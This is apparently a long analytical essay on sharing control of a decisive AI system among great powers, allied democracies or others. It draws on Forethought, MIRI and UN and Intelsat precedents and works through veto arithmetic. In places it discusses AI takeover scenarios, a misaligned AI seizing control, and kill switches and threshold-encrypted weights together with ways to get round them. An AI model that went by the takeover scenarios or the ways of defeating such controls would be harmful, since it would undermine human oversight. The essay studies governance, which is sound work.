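# Who should hold the keys to a decisive AI system: great powers, all states, firms or publics

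## What it means to hold the keys to a decisive AI system

A decisive AI system is an AI system, or a group of them, whose commander could overrule every other actor in the world, including governments and armies. Nobody has built one, but some people who think somebody may propose dividing the authority over it between several parties, so that none of them can use it alone. Each party would hold a key, which is a recognised right to take part in authorising or stopping what the system does. That right can be backed by law, an agreed procedure, or cryptography that makes the machines unusable until enough key holders consent.

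The roster is the list of parties that hold keys, and most of the disagreement is about who belongs on it. Some people would give keys to a small group of great powers, others to a coalition of allied democracies or to all the world's states. Others would give them to the companies that develop AI, to shareholders around the world or to ordinary citizens. Some think nobody should hold such a system.

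### From the first AGI project to a world government

In *AGI and World Government* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar give a short argument for expecting one system to outweigh everything else. The argument concerns whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. MacAskill sets a higher bar in a companion note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which requires the AI to do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

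Every project must decide what to align its AI to, meaning whose instructions and which values to train it to follow. The builders write this down in a constitution or model specification. No such document covers every case, and somebody must have the power to amend it. The obvious choice is to give the final say to the project's governing board. By default, the board then controls the behavior of the AI and of any later systems the project builds.

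An intelligence explosion follows, in which progress becomes very fast because AI does the research that improves AI. If the explosion is large enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Unless other actors check the project quickly, it now has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve world domination. (An annotated version of the note, Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.) MacAskill and Hadshar imagine a project that automates more than 99% of the economy, raises its own army, disarms every other military power without bloodshed and keeps rivals from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. They rightly call this speculative.

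The project then decides what happens next. It might publish the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so that anyone could run and alter it, or it might hand the weights to political leaders. But nobody outside could make it do either, so it would in fact be a world government, even if nobody had set out to found one. People who want to divide the authority therefore have to do it before the project has a decisive system, because afterwards the project could refuse to share control.

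How likely any of this is depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the intelligence explosion is. A faster explosion puts the project further ahead before others react, and a longer one produces a more capable superintelligence. In a more concentrated one, the project needs less outside help, so fewer people have leverage over it. MacAskill and Hadshar think an explosion is fairly likely but do not claim to know how extreme it would be in these respects. They think present evidence cannot rule out one that is extreme in all three. This is a modest claim on which to base a world government. In a footnote to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another posting of the companion note, MacAskill has since given more weight to the possibility that an explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted. In that case, several developers could well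 end up with comparable systems, none of them decisive, and the question of shared keys would be much less urgent.

It also matters who builds the system. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more hard power and can monitor the company and take it over. A government's project has no such overseer, though other states could still bargain for access to the weights by threatening war or withholding components needed to make chips. Those threats are weaker against a consortium of governments, because it has more force, may contain the whole chip supply chain and leaves fewer potential adversaries outside. Adding members therefore makes it harder for insiders to abuse the system but also harder for outsiders to resist the consortium, and anyone choosing the members has to consider both effects.

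Forethought's note opens with some more ordinary ways the argument can fail. Bottlenecks may slow AI progress, competitors may soon catch up, and the effects may arrive slowly enough for existing governments to handle them. States may manage a coordinated global response. Alignment may also fail, and if a misaligned AI takes over, the board has no real authority. A reader who commented on Forethought's annotated version argued that AGI means rule by AI even if alignment succeeds. On this view, human masters could soon make themselves as intelligent as the AI and so stop being human, and an AI built to forbid this would itself be the ruler. The objection seems weaker than the commenter intended, because somebody still chose what the AI permits and forbids, and a key gives its holder that kind of choice.

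The first step, at least, already has a small-scale counterpart. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says that its own legitimate decision-making processes "get the final say" when the company, the businesses that build on Claude and the users disagree about safety. Regulation that Anthropic must comply with can influence those processes. Claude may still refuse to take part in projects it finds morally abhorrent, and it owes no support to a faction inside the company that tries to bypass the official processes. Anthropic also lists an illegitimate seizure of power by Anthropic itself among the worst catastrophes it can think of. These limits are real, but Anthropic wrote them and nobody else controls the text.

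### Release keys and stop keys

Suppose that five parties hold keys to a system and at least three must agree before it acts. Two holders who want to use it for their own ends must recruit a third, and one holder who is bribed, obstinate or unavailable cannot block the other four. This is a 3-of-5 threshold rule. In general, k of n means that at least k of the n holders must agree. At 5 of 5, every holder has a veto. At 1 of 5, any holder can use the system alone, so the keys do not divide control.

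The keys in this example are release keys, which means a holder's agreement counts towards letting the system act or letting someone change or copy it. One case is MacAskill's plan for an international project with nine founding members, the United States and eight allies. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, and it would take two-thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to decrypt them. Forethought's version with footnotes suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it but any smaller number reveal nothing.

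A stop key instead lets its holder halt the system, alone or together with a set number of others. In the same plan, the leaders of all the founding members have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, because MacAskill worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the switches, and passes on a milder variant from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own, which gives it a stop key to only part of the system.

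Bostrom (2025) describes a stop key with a threshold in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Several countries each receive a cryptographic key, which they use to periodically send signed messages to data centres in the United States. The data centres keep running as long as enough messages arrive. If there are five countries and the minimum is two messages, it takes four countries withholding their messages to stop them. Bostrom calls this fractional veto power. In the paper, its purpose is to let foreign countries resist an American attempt to nationalise an AI company or expropriate its investors, but countries could equally use it to halt a system whose behaviour alarmed them.

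Release keys and stop keys carry different risks. If too few holders of release keys agree, the system stays idle, which is safe unless the world urgently needs it to do something. If enough of them agree to a release that should not happen, the damage may be permanent, since whoever handles the decrypted weights can keep a copy. A stop key gives its holder power, even though it cannot make the system do anything and so looks safer to give to a party that the others distrust. A state that can switch off everybody's data centres can demand concessions for leaving them on, and a halt at the wrong moment could let a rival project catch up. A stop key also works only on the machines it is connected to, so it cannot stop a copy of the weights that somebody runs elsewhere.

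All of this assumes that engineers and lawyers can make the keys bind in practice. Otherwise, there is no point in asking who should hold them. However well the keyholders are chosen, the host state (the state where the developer or the main data centres are located) could send soldiers to seize the hardware. Engineers with an unencrypted copy of the system and the skill to run it could also carry on without the other keyholders.

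### Which decisions need several keys

Hardly any of the thousands of decisions in an AI project call for a vote among states. If five parties had to approve every experiment and chip purchase, the project would move very slowly, and a less careful competitor might overtake it. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) concludes that, under its own plan, most of the benefits of an international project come from giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions, while the United States runs the project from day to day.

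The four most important decisions are what to align the AI to, whether to release its weights, whether to deploy it, and whether to use force against a rival project or a country that refuses to comply. Alignment determines how the AI behaves in cases nobody foresaw, and nobody can take back released weights. Forethought's draft treaty classes constraints on alignment, release of weights and deployment as major decisions, which need more than a simple majority. It does not list the use of force. The nearest item is "enforcement of Intelsat for AGI's agreements", where "Intelsat for AGI" is MacAskill's name for the project, after the international consortium that built the first global satellite network. The omission seems a serious gap in a plan made with the possibility of world government in mind.

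The same list includes amendments to the treaty and the exclusion of would-be members. These belong there even though they look procedural, because a bare majority that could change the membership or lower the threshold would in effect hold all the keys.

The line between routine and major decisions is easier to define in advance than to maintain during an intelligence explosion. Bostrom compares this to a military campaign, which cannot be run by regulations and depends on the judgement of commanders in the field. The faster events move, the more the outcome depends on the values and competence of the people in charge. If a director lets the system redesign its own training overnight, that seemingly routine order may settle what the system is aligned to. Key holders would need to know about such orders in time, which a right to vote does not by itself ensure.

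### Who decides today

Companies now decide, under the law of their host states. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading American developers as largely regulating themselves with President Trump's blessing, although the White House has also told them that reporting security incidents and remedying the harm is "not optional". No AI system currently runs under shared keys of the kind described here.

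Control inside a company can be split. At Anthropic, an independent trust elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026 on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. None of this gives a foreign government or a citizen a say over what Claude is aligned to. The American government, as the host state, has much more say. Bostrom points out that it can block a product and, under the Defense Production Act, force a company to disclose its capabilities and put government orders first.

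### Four tests for a roster

Any replacement for this arrangement has to be judged on four criteria. The first is speed, meaning whether enough key holders can agree in time when a rival is close behind or the system is misbehaving. The second is resistance to collusion, meaning how hard it would be for enough holders to agree to use the system for themselves against everyone else. The third is legitimacy, meaning whether the people who would live under the holders' decisions have good reason to accept the holders' right to make them. The fourth is the effect on excluded states, which have no key even if the holders promise them benefits. Fear of a world government could drive these states to steal the weights, cut corners on safety in a race of their own or attack the data centres.

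## A small club of great powers

The argument for a small club starts from what a state could do without a key. A country that can build a comparable system, or bomb the data centres that house this one, can already obstruct whoever commands it, at least until the system is strong enough to disarm that country. A key would add little to its power and would let it object without building a rival system or launching an attack. A country that can do neither would gain a great deal of power from a key, but leaving it out does not put the system at risk, and every extra holder slows agreement. Someone mainly worried about war and a reckless race would therefore give keys only to the states able to start them.

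The size of the club depends on which capability qualifies a state for membership. Only the United States and China are home to many of the companies that build the most capable models, but far more countries could destroy a data centre. The usual model for a larger club is the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), all of which have nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have them too, and Taiwan and the Netherlands could cut off the supply of advanced chips. Capability alone is therefore a better argument for a club of two, or of about a dozen, than for a club of five. The main advantage of choosing the five is that governments already tolerate that list.

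### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other states could join. It comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. The treaty would forbid superintelligence, for decades if necessary, so its council would never decide what a superintelligence does. It is still useful here because it spells out how two rivals might share authority over AI.

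The treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. That is slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in mid-2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, who must be present at the facility. Smaller runs need no approval.

An Executive Council sits above the inspectors, initially with only the United States and China as members. It adopts every proactive decision by consensus. It also appoints and can recall the Director-General of a technical body that tracks chips and updates the rules, and each Council member can veto that body's decisions. In an emergency the Director-General can change the training limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

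Most disagreements on this council would be harmless. If Washington wants to permit a large training run and Beijing does not, the ban stays in place. The emergency clause is weaker because its restrictions lapse by default. If somebody discovers a training method that makes runs of 10^23 operations dangerous, the Director-General can lower the limit to match. But thirty days later the limit goes back up unless both governments have agreed to keep it down, so either of them could restore the danger by doing nothing. A limit that never changes also loosens in effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, so after two years of deadlock the same limit would allow capabilities that once took nine times as much computation. The treaty restricts research partly to slow this down. A better rule would let emergency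 restrictions stand until both members agreed to lift them, though that would give the Director-General a good deal of power.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for starting the council with only the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They think the two together could bring in nearly everyone else with offers of security and access to permitted AI, backed by sanctions, and that a council with few members can adapt faster. They expect that other states with significant power or leverage may join it. MIRI is less sure in its own *Summary*, which describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. Taiwan, where TSMC makes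 most of the world's AI chips, would have no vote but would accept inspections and declare itself bound, as it does with the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a much larger council. The Security Council's permanent members hold five of its fifteen seats, and elected members hold the other ten. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing the Director-General or exempting a large training run needs two-thirds. That is ten votes when everyone attends, so the ten elected members could do either against the wishes of all five great powers. This is hard to reconcile with the reason for giving great powers keys, because a state that could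 build a rival system has little reason to stay in a body that can outvote it on whether to build one.

### A joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose that the United States and China build advanced AI together. The winner of a race, they argue, may gain unassailable military dominance, which could mean annihilation for the loser if war breaks out. A country that falls behind therefore has a reason to attack while it still can. Both countries would be safer if they obtained the technology at the same time, since neither could then dominate the other.

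They think disarmament, the familiar way out of an arms race, would fail here. Giving up missiles frees money for hospitals, but a country that gives up frontier AI also loses the medicines and economic growth that the same models could have produced. However, copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so if the leader hands over its model, the other side catches up immediately and neither wins the race.

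Neither government would believe the other's promise to share, because each could keep its best model secret and pass on an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib propose making the shared laboratory the best in the world, so that each country would know the models it receives are at the frontier. They imagine merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI with DeepSeek, and paying enough to attract the best researchers from both countries. The two governments would put their AI investment into the laboratory, which would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The countries would also split the computing power that runs the models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies. Since they would no longer be racing each other, both could afford to spend more on safety.

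This argument is attractive, but it does not lead to shared keys, because once the laboratory has delivered the two versions, each government can use its own without asking the other. That is a 1-of-2 rule. Their equal strength restrains them, but during an intelligence explosion either could secretly use its half of the computers to improve its own version, and a lead of a few months might be enough to remove that restraint. The laboratory stays the best in the world only if both governments keep sending it their best people and ideas, and each has the same reason to doubt that the other will do so as it had to doubt a promise to share models. Inspections might help, but the laboratory cannot replace them.

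The leading country also has the least reason to join. Suppose a government values world dominance at 100, a shared lead at 80 and defeat at 0. It does better by joining the joint laboratory unless it thinks its chance of winning the race is above 80%. Two rivals cannot both have a chance that high, but the leader may, and both can believe they do if they are overconfident. Goldstein and Salib write that all a country loses by choosing peace is "giving up a shot at ruling the world", but that is a large loss for a government that expects to win.

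### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In May 2026, OpenAI backed a global governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. As reported, its tasks do not include authorising or stopping anyone's system, so members would not hold a key. OpenAI renewed its call for a US-led coalition in September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (2026).

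At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said the United States was against global rules that could control or stifle AI, while President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But the Trump administration does talk to Beijing directly. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), the legal scholar Kevin Werbach argued that the hard problems of AI oversight need the direct involvement of both leading powers, whatever international organisations do.

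The talks are recent and modest. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the U.S. and Chinese governments had held a first AI dialogue by late September 2026. Days later they announced a standing dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he also expected them to compare methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

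Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should start without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

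Neither country has offered the other a say over its AI, such as letting a Chinese inspector stop an American training run. The warning channel only lets one government tell the other that something has gone wrong, and each side can use its own general as the human the military pledge requires. Still, the agreements suggest that an arrangement between two countries is easier to start than a larger body, since an American president who rejects global rules has made both of them with China.

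### The veto of 1945

The UN Security Council, now eighty years old, is the closest precedent for a club of great powers that holds the keys. Its founders had just seen an alternative, the League of Nations, fail. The United States never joined the League because President Wilson could not get the treaty through the Senate. To avoid repeating this, Roosevelt and Truman brought senior Republicans into the planning. In a research note for Forethought on the origins of the UN Charter, van der Merwe and Hadshar tentatively conclude that some kind of veto was bound to emerge, although several of its details could have been different.

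American officials did most of the drafting of the UN Charter, and by the end of December 1943 they had a text with a small executive council in which the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China could each veto security decisions. The four powers agreed the basics of the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944. At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled which decisions the veto would cover. France became the fifth permanent member. At the San Francisco conference, which opened that April, several of the other states tried to narrow the veto, but they gave way when the great powers made clear that they would not create the organisation without it. Gladwyn Jebb, one of the British delegates, thought the League had failed because the great powers disagreed about essentials, a problem that no machinery could fix, even though the League's had been nearly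 perfect.

Under Article 27 of the Charter, a decision of substance now needs nine votes out of fifteen and fails if any permanent member votes against it. An abstention does not block it. The permanent five therefore need the votes of at least four of the ten elected members, and any seven elected members can stop a proposal by withholding their votes. Procedural decisions need nine votes from any members.

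The permanent members have cast more than 300 vetoes since 1946. The Soviet Union and later Russia account for about half and the United States for more than a quarter, while Britain and France have not used theirs since 1989. The veto has not paralysed the Council, which has adopted around 2,800 resolutions since 1946, but vetoes are most common when a permanent member or its close ally is a party to the conflict. In February 2022 eleven members voted to deplore the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia blocked the resolution with the only vote against. In June 2025 the United States blocked a resolution for a ceasefire in Gaza that the other fourteen members supported. The veto count excludes drafts that sponsors never put to a vote because they expected a veto.

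A club controlling a decisive AI system would probably do worse than the Council's average. The permanent members often agree about a civil war in a country that matters little to any of them, but they would all care a great deal about what a decisive system is aligned to and whom it may use force against, so they would find it harder to agree.

### When the members cannot agree

A deadlock over a release only leaves the system idle, and a club that fears misuse more than delay might welcome a few wrongly blocked proposals. Emergencies are harder, and the number of members matters more in them. If each member independently had a 90% chance of backing a sound emergency measure, two members would both back it 81% of the time, but all five only 59%. The club can avoid deadlock over a halt by letting any member order one alone, but this also gives each member a means of blackmail. That solution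 doesn't work for decisions that require the system to do something. For those, the Director-General's thirty-day powers in the MIRI draft are about the best available compromise, because the Director-General can act immediately but cannot make the measure permanent.

Neither device helps when the emergency is a member's own conduct. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. Under the MIRI draft, a council of two would arbitrate disputes even if one of them was the accused. The draft gets round this by letting states act first. A country with credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence may impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the facility, and the Council reviews any attack afterwards. In practice, then, each great power in this club still relies on its army to restrain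 the other.

### A list that outlives its reasons

The permanent members of the UN Security Council were the main victors of the Second World War. Eighty years later, India has more people than any of them and no permanent seat. Amending the Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent ones, so each of them can block any change to its own position. The Council's only enlargement, in 1965, added four elected seats. The government in Taipei kept China's seat until 1971, twenty-two years after it lost the mainland. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council over this in June 1950, so he was not there to veto military help for South Korea.

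AI could make a list of members obsolete much sooner. A country years behind when the members sign could have a rival system ready after one research breakthrough or a surge in chip production. The MIRI draft provides for a review every three years, but all existing council members must agree to any amendment. A fixed expiry date would be better protection, since the club would have to renegotiate its membership or lose its authority. The members could also tie seats to a measure such as share of the world's AI chips, but that would reward countries for building up what the club wants to limit.

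All this depends on power continuing to shift outside the club, which may not happen if the system is decisive. The Security Council's list of permanent members is out of date because India and others grew stronger without being on it. Holders of a decisive system could keep their own list accurate by keeping everyone else weak. An expiry date would therefore have to bind them before the system was strong enough for them to ignore it.

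### Two rivals who divide the world

If two rival powers hold the keys, a single bargain between them is enough to allow collusion, even though each wants to stop the other from gaining. The United States and China could agree to leave each other alone and use the system on everybody else, with a sphere of influence for each. The joint laboratory is open to the same abuse. Goldstein and Salib note that neither superpower could dominate the other, but that would not protect countries such as Brazil or Indonesia.

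This could happen without the two governments becoming friends, because they already share some interests against outsiders and their own citizens. Werbach observes that both have pushed to use facial recognition and AI in law enforcement, and suggests that they might cooperate to resist international limits on such uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse. They answer that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence, and that a halt gives the world time to build something better. That is a fair defence of a halt, but a much less persuasive defence of a council that would use the system. If two governments hold the keys, two leaders may in practice control the system, which is near the low end of the one-to-ten range that Scher and colleagues fear.

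A club of five is harder to corrupt because all five must share the proceeds. But each member can demand a free hand in its own region in return for its consent, much as the permanent members of the Security Council have long used their vetoes to protect allies. People rarely mention the Council's better safeguard, which is that the permanent members also need four votes from outside their own ranks. A great-power club could copy this by requiring some elected states to approve every release. That would slow decisions somewhat, and it would work only as long as the great powers could not bribe or frighten those states into agreeing.

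## A coalition of allied democracies led by the United States

The United States could share the keys with its allies rather than with China. The most detailed version of this option is MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought published in January 2026. MacAskill calls it work in progress from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue, and "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The specifics are still worth examining, because small changes to the voting rules determine whether the allies have any power.

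### Nine founders

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share secret intelligence under the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips, which gives them leverage over anyone building AI. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

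The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own a combined 15%. The project would reserve another 10% for all countries in good standing, meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack the members. It would divide half of that share equally among these countries and the other half by population. It would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity, while companies and individuals would have no vote.

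One or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would do the work under contract. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, and members would agree not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project.

MacAskill thinks most of the benefit comes from two features. A temporary monopoly lets the project slow down or pause for a few months during an intelligence explosion without a competitor overtaking it. Allied votes make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. A purely American project would lack those votes, and private companies would probably keep racing each other. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but MacAskill considers it less feasible and more prone to Security Council deadlock.

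He expects democracies to restrain each other for two reasons. Each would fear being dominated by the others and so would insist on checks. And since few democratic leaders want to be dictators, the median leader in a group is much less likely to want to be one than a single leader picked at random.

His main doubts are that nobody has governed anything this way before, that a committee of governments may decide slowly and badly, and that the project may concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. More members also make secrets harder to keep. He has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to solve alignment. He concedes that the list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any international control.

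### Counting the votes

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States can veto these because everyone else together holds at most 48% of the votes. Its partners' 15% falls short of the more than one-third needed to block a major decision by vote, but any four of them can block one by refusing as founders.

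If no country outside the founding group votes in favour, the United States needs the votes of all eight partners to release the model weights. Release requires 66.7% of the votes, and the United States holds 52% and the partners 15%, which makes 67%. The United States could do without one partner only if that partner held less than a third of a percentage point, as New Zealand might if the partners' shares matched the size of their economies. With enough votes from outside investors, the United States could release the weights with the support of five partners.

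These sums count all the equity as voting equity, but equity sold to companies carries no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77 points would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of them, or 67.5%, enough to meet the two-thirds threshold alone. It would also meet the threshold at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%, unless unsold equity counts towards the total. It is unclear whether countries that own part of the reserved 10% without joining could vote. If they could not, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies had bought 12 of the 23 points.

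The founders' rule would then be the only restraint on the United States, and MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out. Under the draft, a major decision needs only two-thirds of the vote share. Read literally, the draft could let the United States choose what the AI is aligned to, release the weights and amend the treaty without any other country's consent. MacAskill presumably did not intend this, since his main plan includes the rule. A real treaty would have to include the rule, and should also cap the American share of the votes below two-thirds.

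### Half the data centres

Decrypting the weights, by contrast, takes six founders, and on its face the rule does not require the United States to be one of them. Six of its partners could therefore unlock a system that they could not win a vote to release. This may be useful, although it looks like a mistake. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. If American troops seized the American half, six partners could unlock the weights and run the system on their own half, leaving the United States with a rival instead of a monopoly. This works only if the partners have a complete encrypted copy and engineers who can run it, and the companies under contract would probably be American.

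The encryption does less to stop the seizure itself. A system already running in an American data centre does not need decrypting again, unless special hardware requires repeated authorisation. Soldiers could also cut the cables to the allies' kill switches. The switches would still work only if the machines shut down whenever the allies' messages stopped arriving, as in Bostrom's scheme. Even then, whoever holds the building has time to look for a way around the shutdown.

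The safeguards would therefore mainly provide warning and delay. A takeover that might otherwise have been quiet would openly breach a treaty, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could respond by cutting off supplies to American chip buyers. That threat is serious while the project still needs new chips every year, but it would matter much less once the United States had enough chips or a system that could build its own supply chain.

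### How Intelsat voted

The best evidence for the plan is that the United States once accepted something similar. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes the precedent. In May 1961, weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first man in space, President Kennedy committed the United States to a global system of communications satellites. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build it with other nations. In August 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements creating Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. The first satellite launched in April 1965, and the network reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

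Each country's share of the votes was based on its expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1% in 1964, while the annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives 61.0%. New members reduced everyone else's share, but together they could never hold more than 17%, so the American share could not fall below about 50.5%.

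Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States also needed some European support. Any one of Britain (8.4), France (6.1) or West Germany (6.1) would have been enough. But for budgets, contracts, launches and the type of satellite, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed after sixty days. That matched the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan, which American negotiators had insisted on including as a counterweight to the Europeans. On these questions, a united Europe could therefore only delay the United States. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

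The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, ended the majority Washington had been guaranteed nine years earlier and allowed other members to outvote it. Under the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. With 40%, the United States could block a decision by the first route alone, but to block one by the second it needed three other governors on a board of about twenty.

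This is good evidence that the United States can accept weighted voting that gives its allies some influence. Its reasons were particular to satellites, though. It wanted to win over developing countries, which would have been harder if it had imposed a system, and it needed other countries to build or allow ground stations. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) said that American bargaining power might be at its peak in the early years, and predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent terms in return for letting COMSAT run the system at first. Washington gave up later influence, which it valued less, to control the early choices.

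The United States also kept control of its rockets, which gave it power that the other members of Intelsat could not outvote. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memo, pointed out that no country could set up a regional satellite system without someone to launch it, and advised refusing to launch any satellite that conflicted with Intelsat's objectives. The United States later offered the Europeans some assurance about launches, but according to a US State Department record it would not promise in advance to launch a satellite that Intelsat had found against. In the AGI plan, the data centres on American soil would give Washington a similar hold over the project, however the members voted.

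Military use almost spoiled the Intelsat arrangement. In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to share the commercial satellites, and Sweden and Austria reportedly answered that they could not join a system half reserved for the American military, according to *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State*. The armed forces ended up with separate satellites, which left Intelsat free to be mostly commercial. Nobody could separate the military part of a decisive AI system this way, because its ability to overrule every army makes it decisive.

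### The Multilateral Force

NATO's Multilateral Force, a 1960s plan to share control of nuclear missiles, is a closer comparison on that point, and it failed. Soviet missiles could by then reach American cities, and Europeans had begun to doubt that the United States would risk those cities to defend theirs, as the Wilson Center recounts. In December 1960 Secretary of State Christian Herter offered NATO five submarines with eighty Polaris missiles, according to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates*. The plan later became 25 surface ships that looked like merchant vessels, each with eight missiles and a crew from several countries. *An Analysis of the MLF* gives three purposes for the force: to let allies without nuclear weapons take part in their own nuclear defence, to discourage them from building such weapons, and to hold the alliance together.

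Time's *Multibafflement* (1963) reported that the United States at first offered its allies a voice in the proposed nuclear force and left them to devise the formula, which mostly perplexed them. No formula suited everyone. Washington meant to keep an absolute veto over firing the missiles for the foreseeable future. West Germany was to pay 40% of the cost, and its defence minister talked openly of persuading the Americans to give up their veto once the force existed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF*. The Spectator (1964) argued that Britain had to have its own veto over any new nuclear force in Europe, and that the allies no longer shared enough political purpose to sustain one.

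Britain refused to join. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018), the plan lost support on both sides of the Atlantic at the end of 1964 and was quietly abandoned in 1965. *Killing the MLF?* argues that the plan still had important supporters in Washington and Bonn well into 1966, and gives the British some of the credit for ending it. In December 1966 NATO set up a Nuclear Planning Group instead, in which allies consult on nuclear policy.

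The plan had a deeper problem than the quarrel over vetoes, because the allies were being asked to pay for a share of control that would have been of little use to them. Even if they had won a veto over the joint ships, it would not have restrained the United States, which kept a far larger arsenal of its own outside the force. And because of the American veto, they could not have used the ships when Washington held back, which was the case they worried about.

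Intelsat for AGI is better designed in this respect, because its members agree to stop frontier training outside the project. If they keep that promise, an allied veto covers the only frontier system. But the draft treaty lets a member train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside the project if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Approving such runs and changing the limit are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could do both with its own 52%. The inspections would still apply, but both powers belong on the list, because otherwise the United States could end up with a second frontier system outside the allied veto.

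### Would the allies refuse?

The argument about the median leader is stronger than it first appears, because a major decision needs more than the median leader's support. If each of the nine leaders independently has a 10% chance of supporting an attempt to seize power with the system, the chance that the American leader and at least five of the eight partners support it is about 1 in 23,000.

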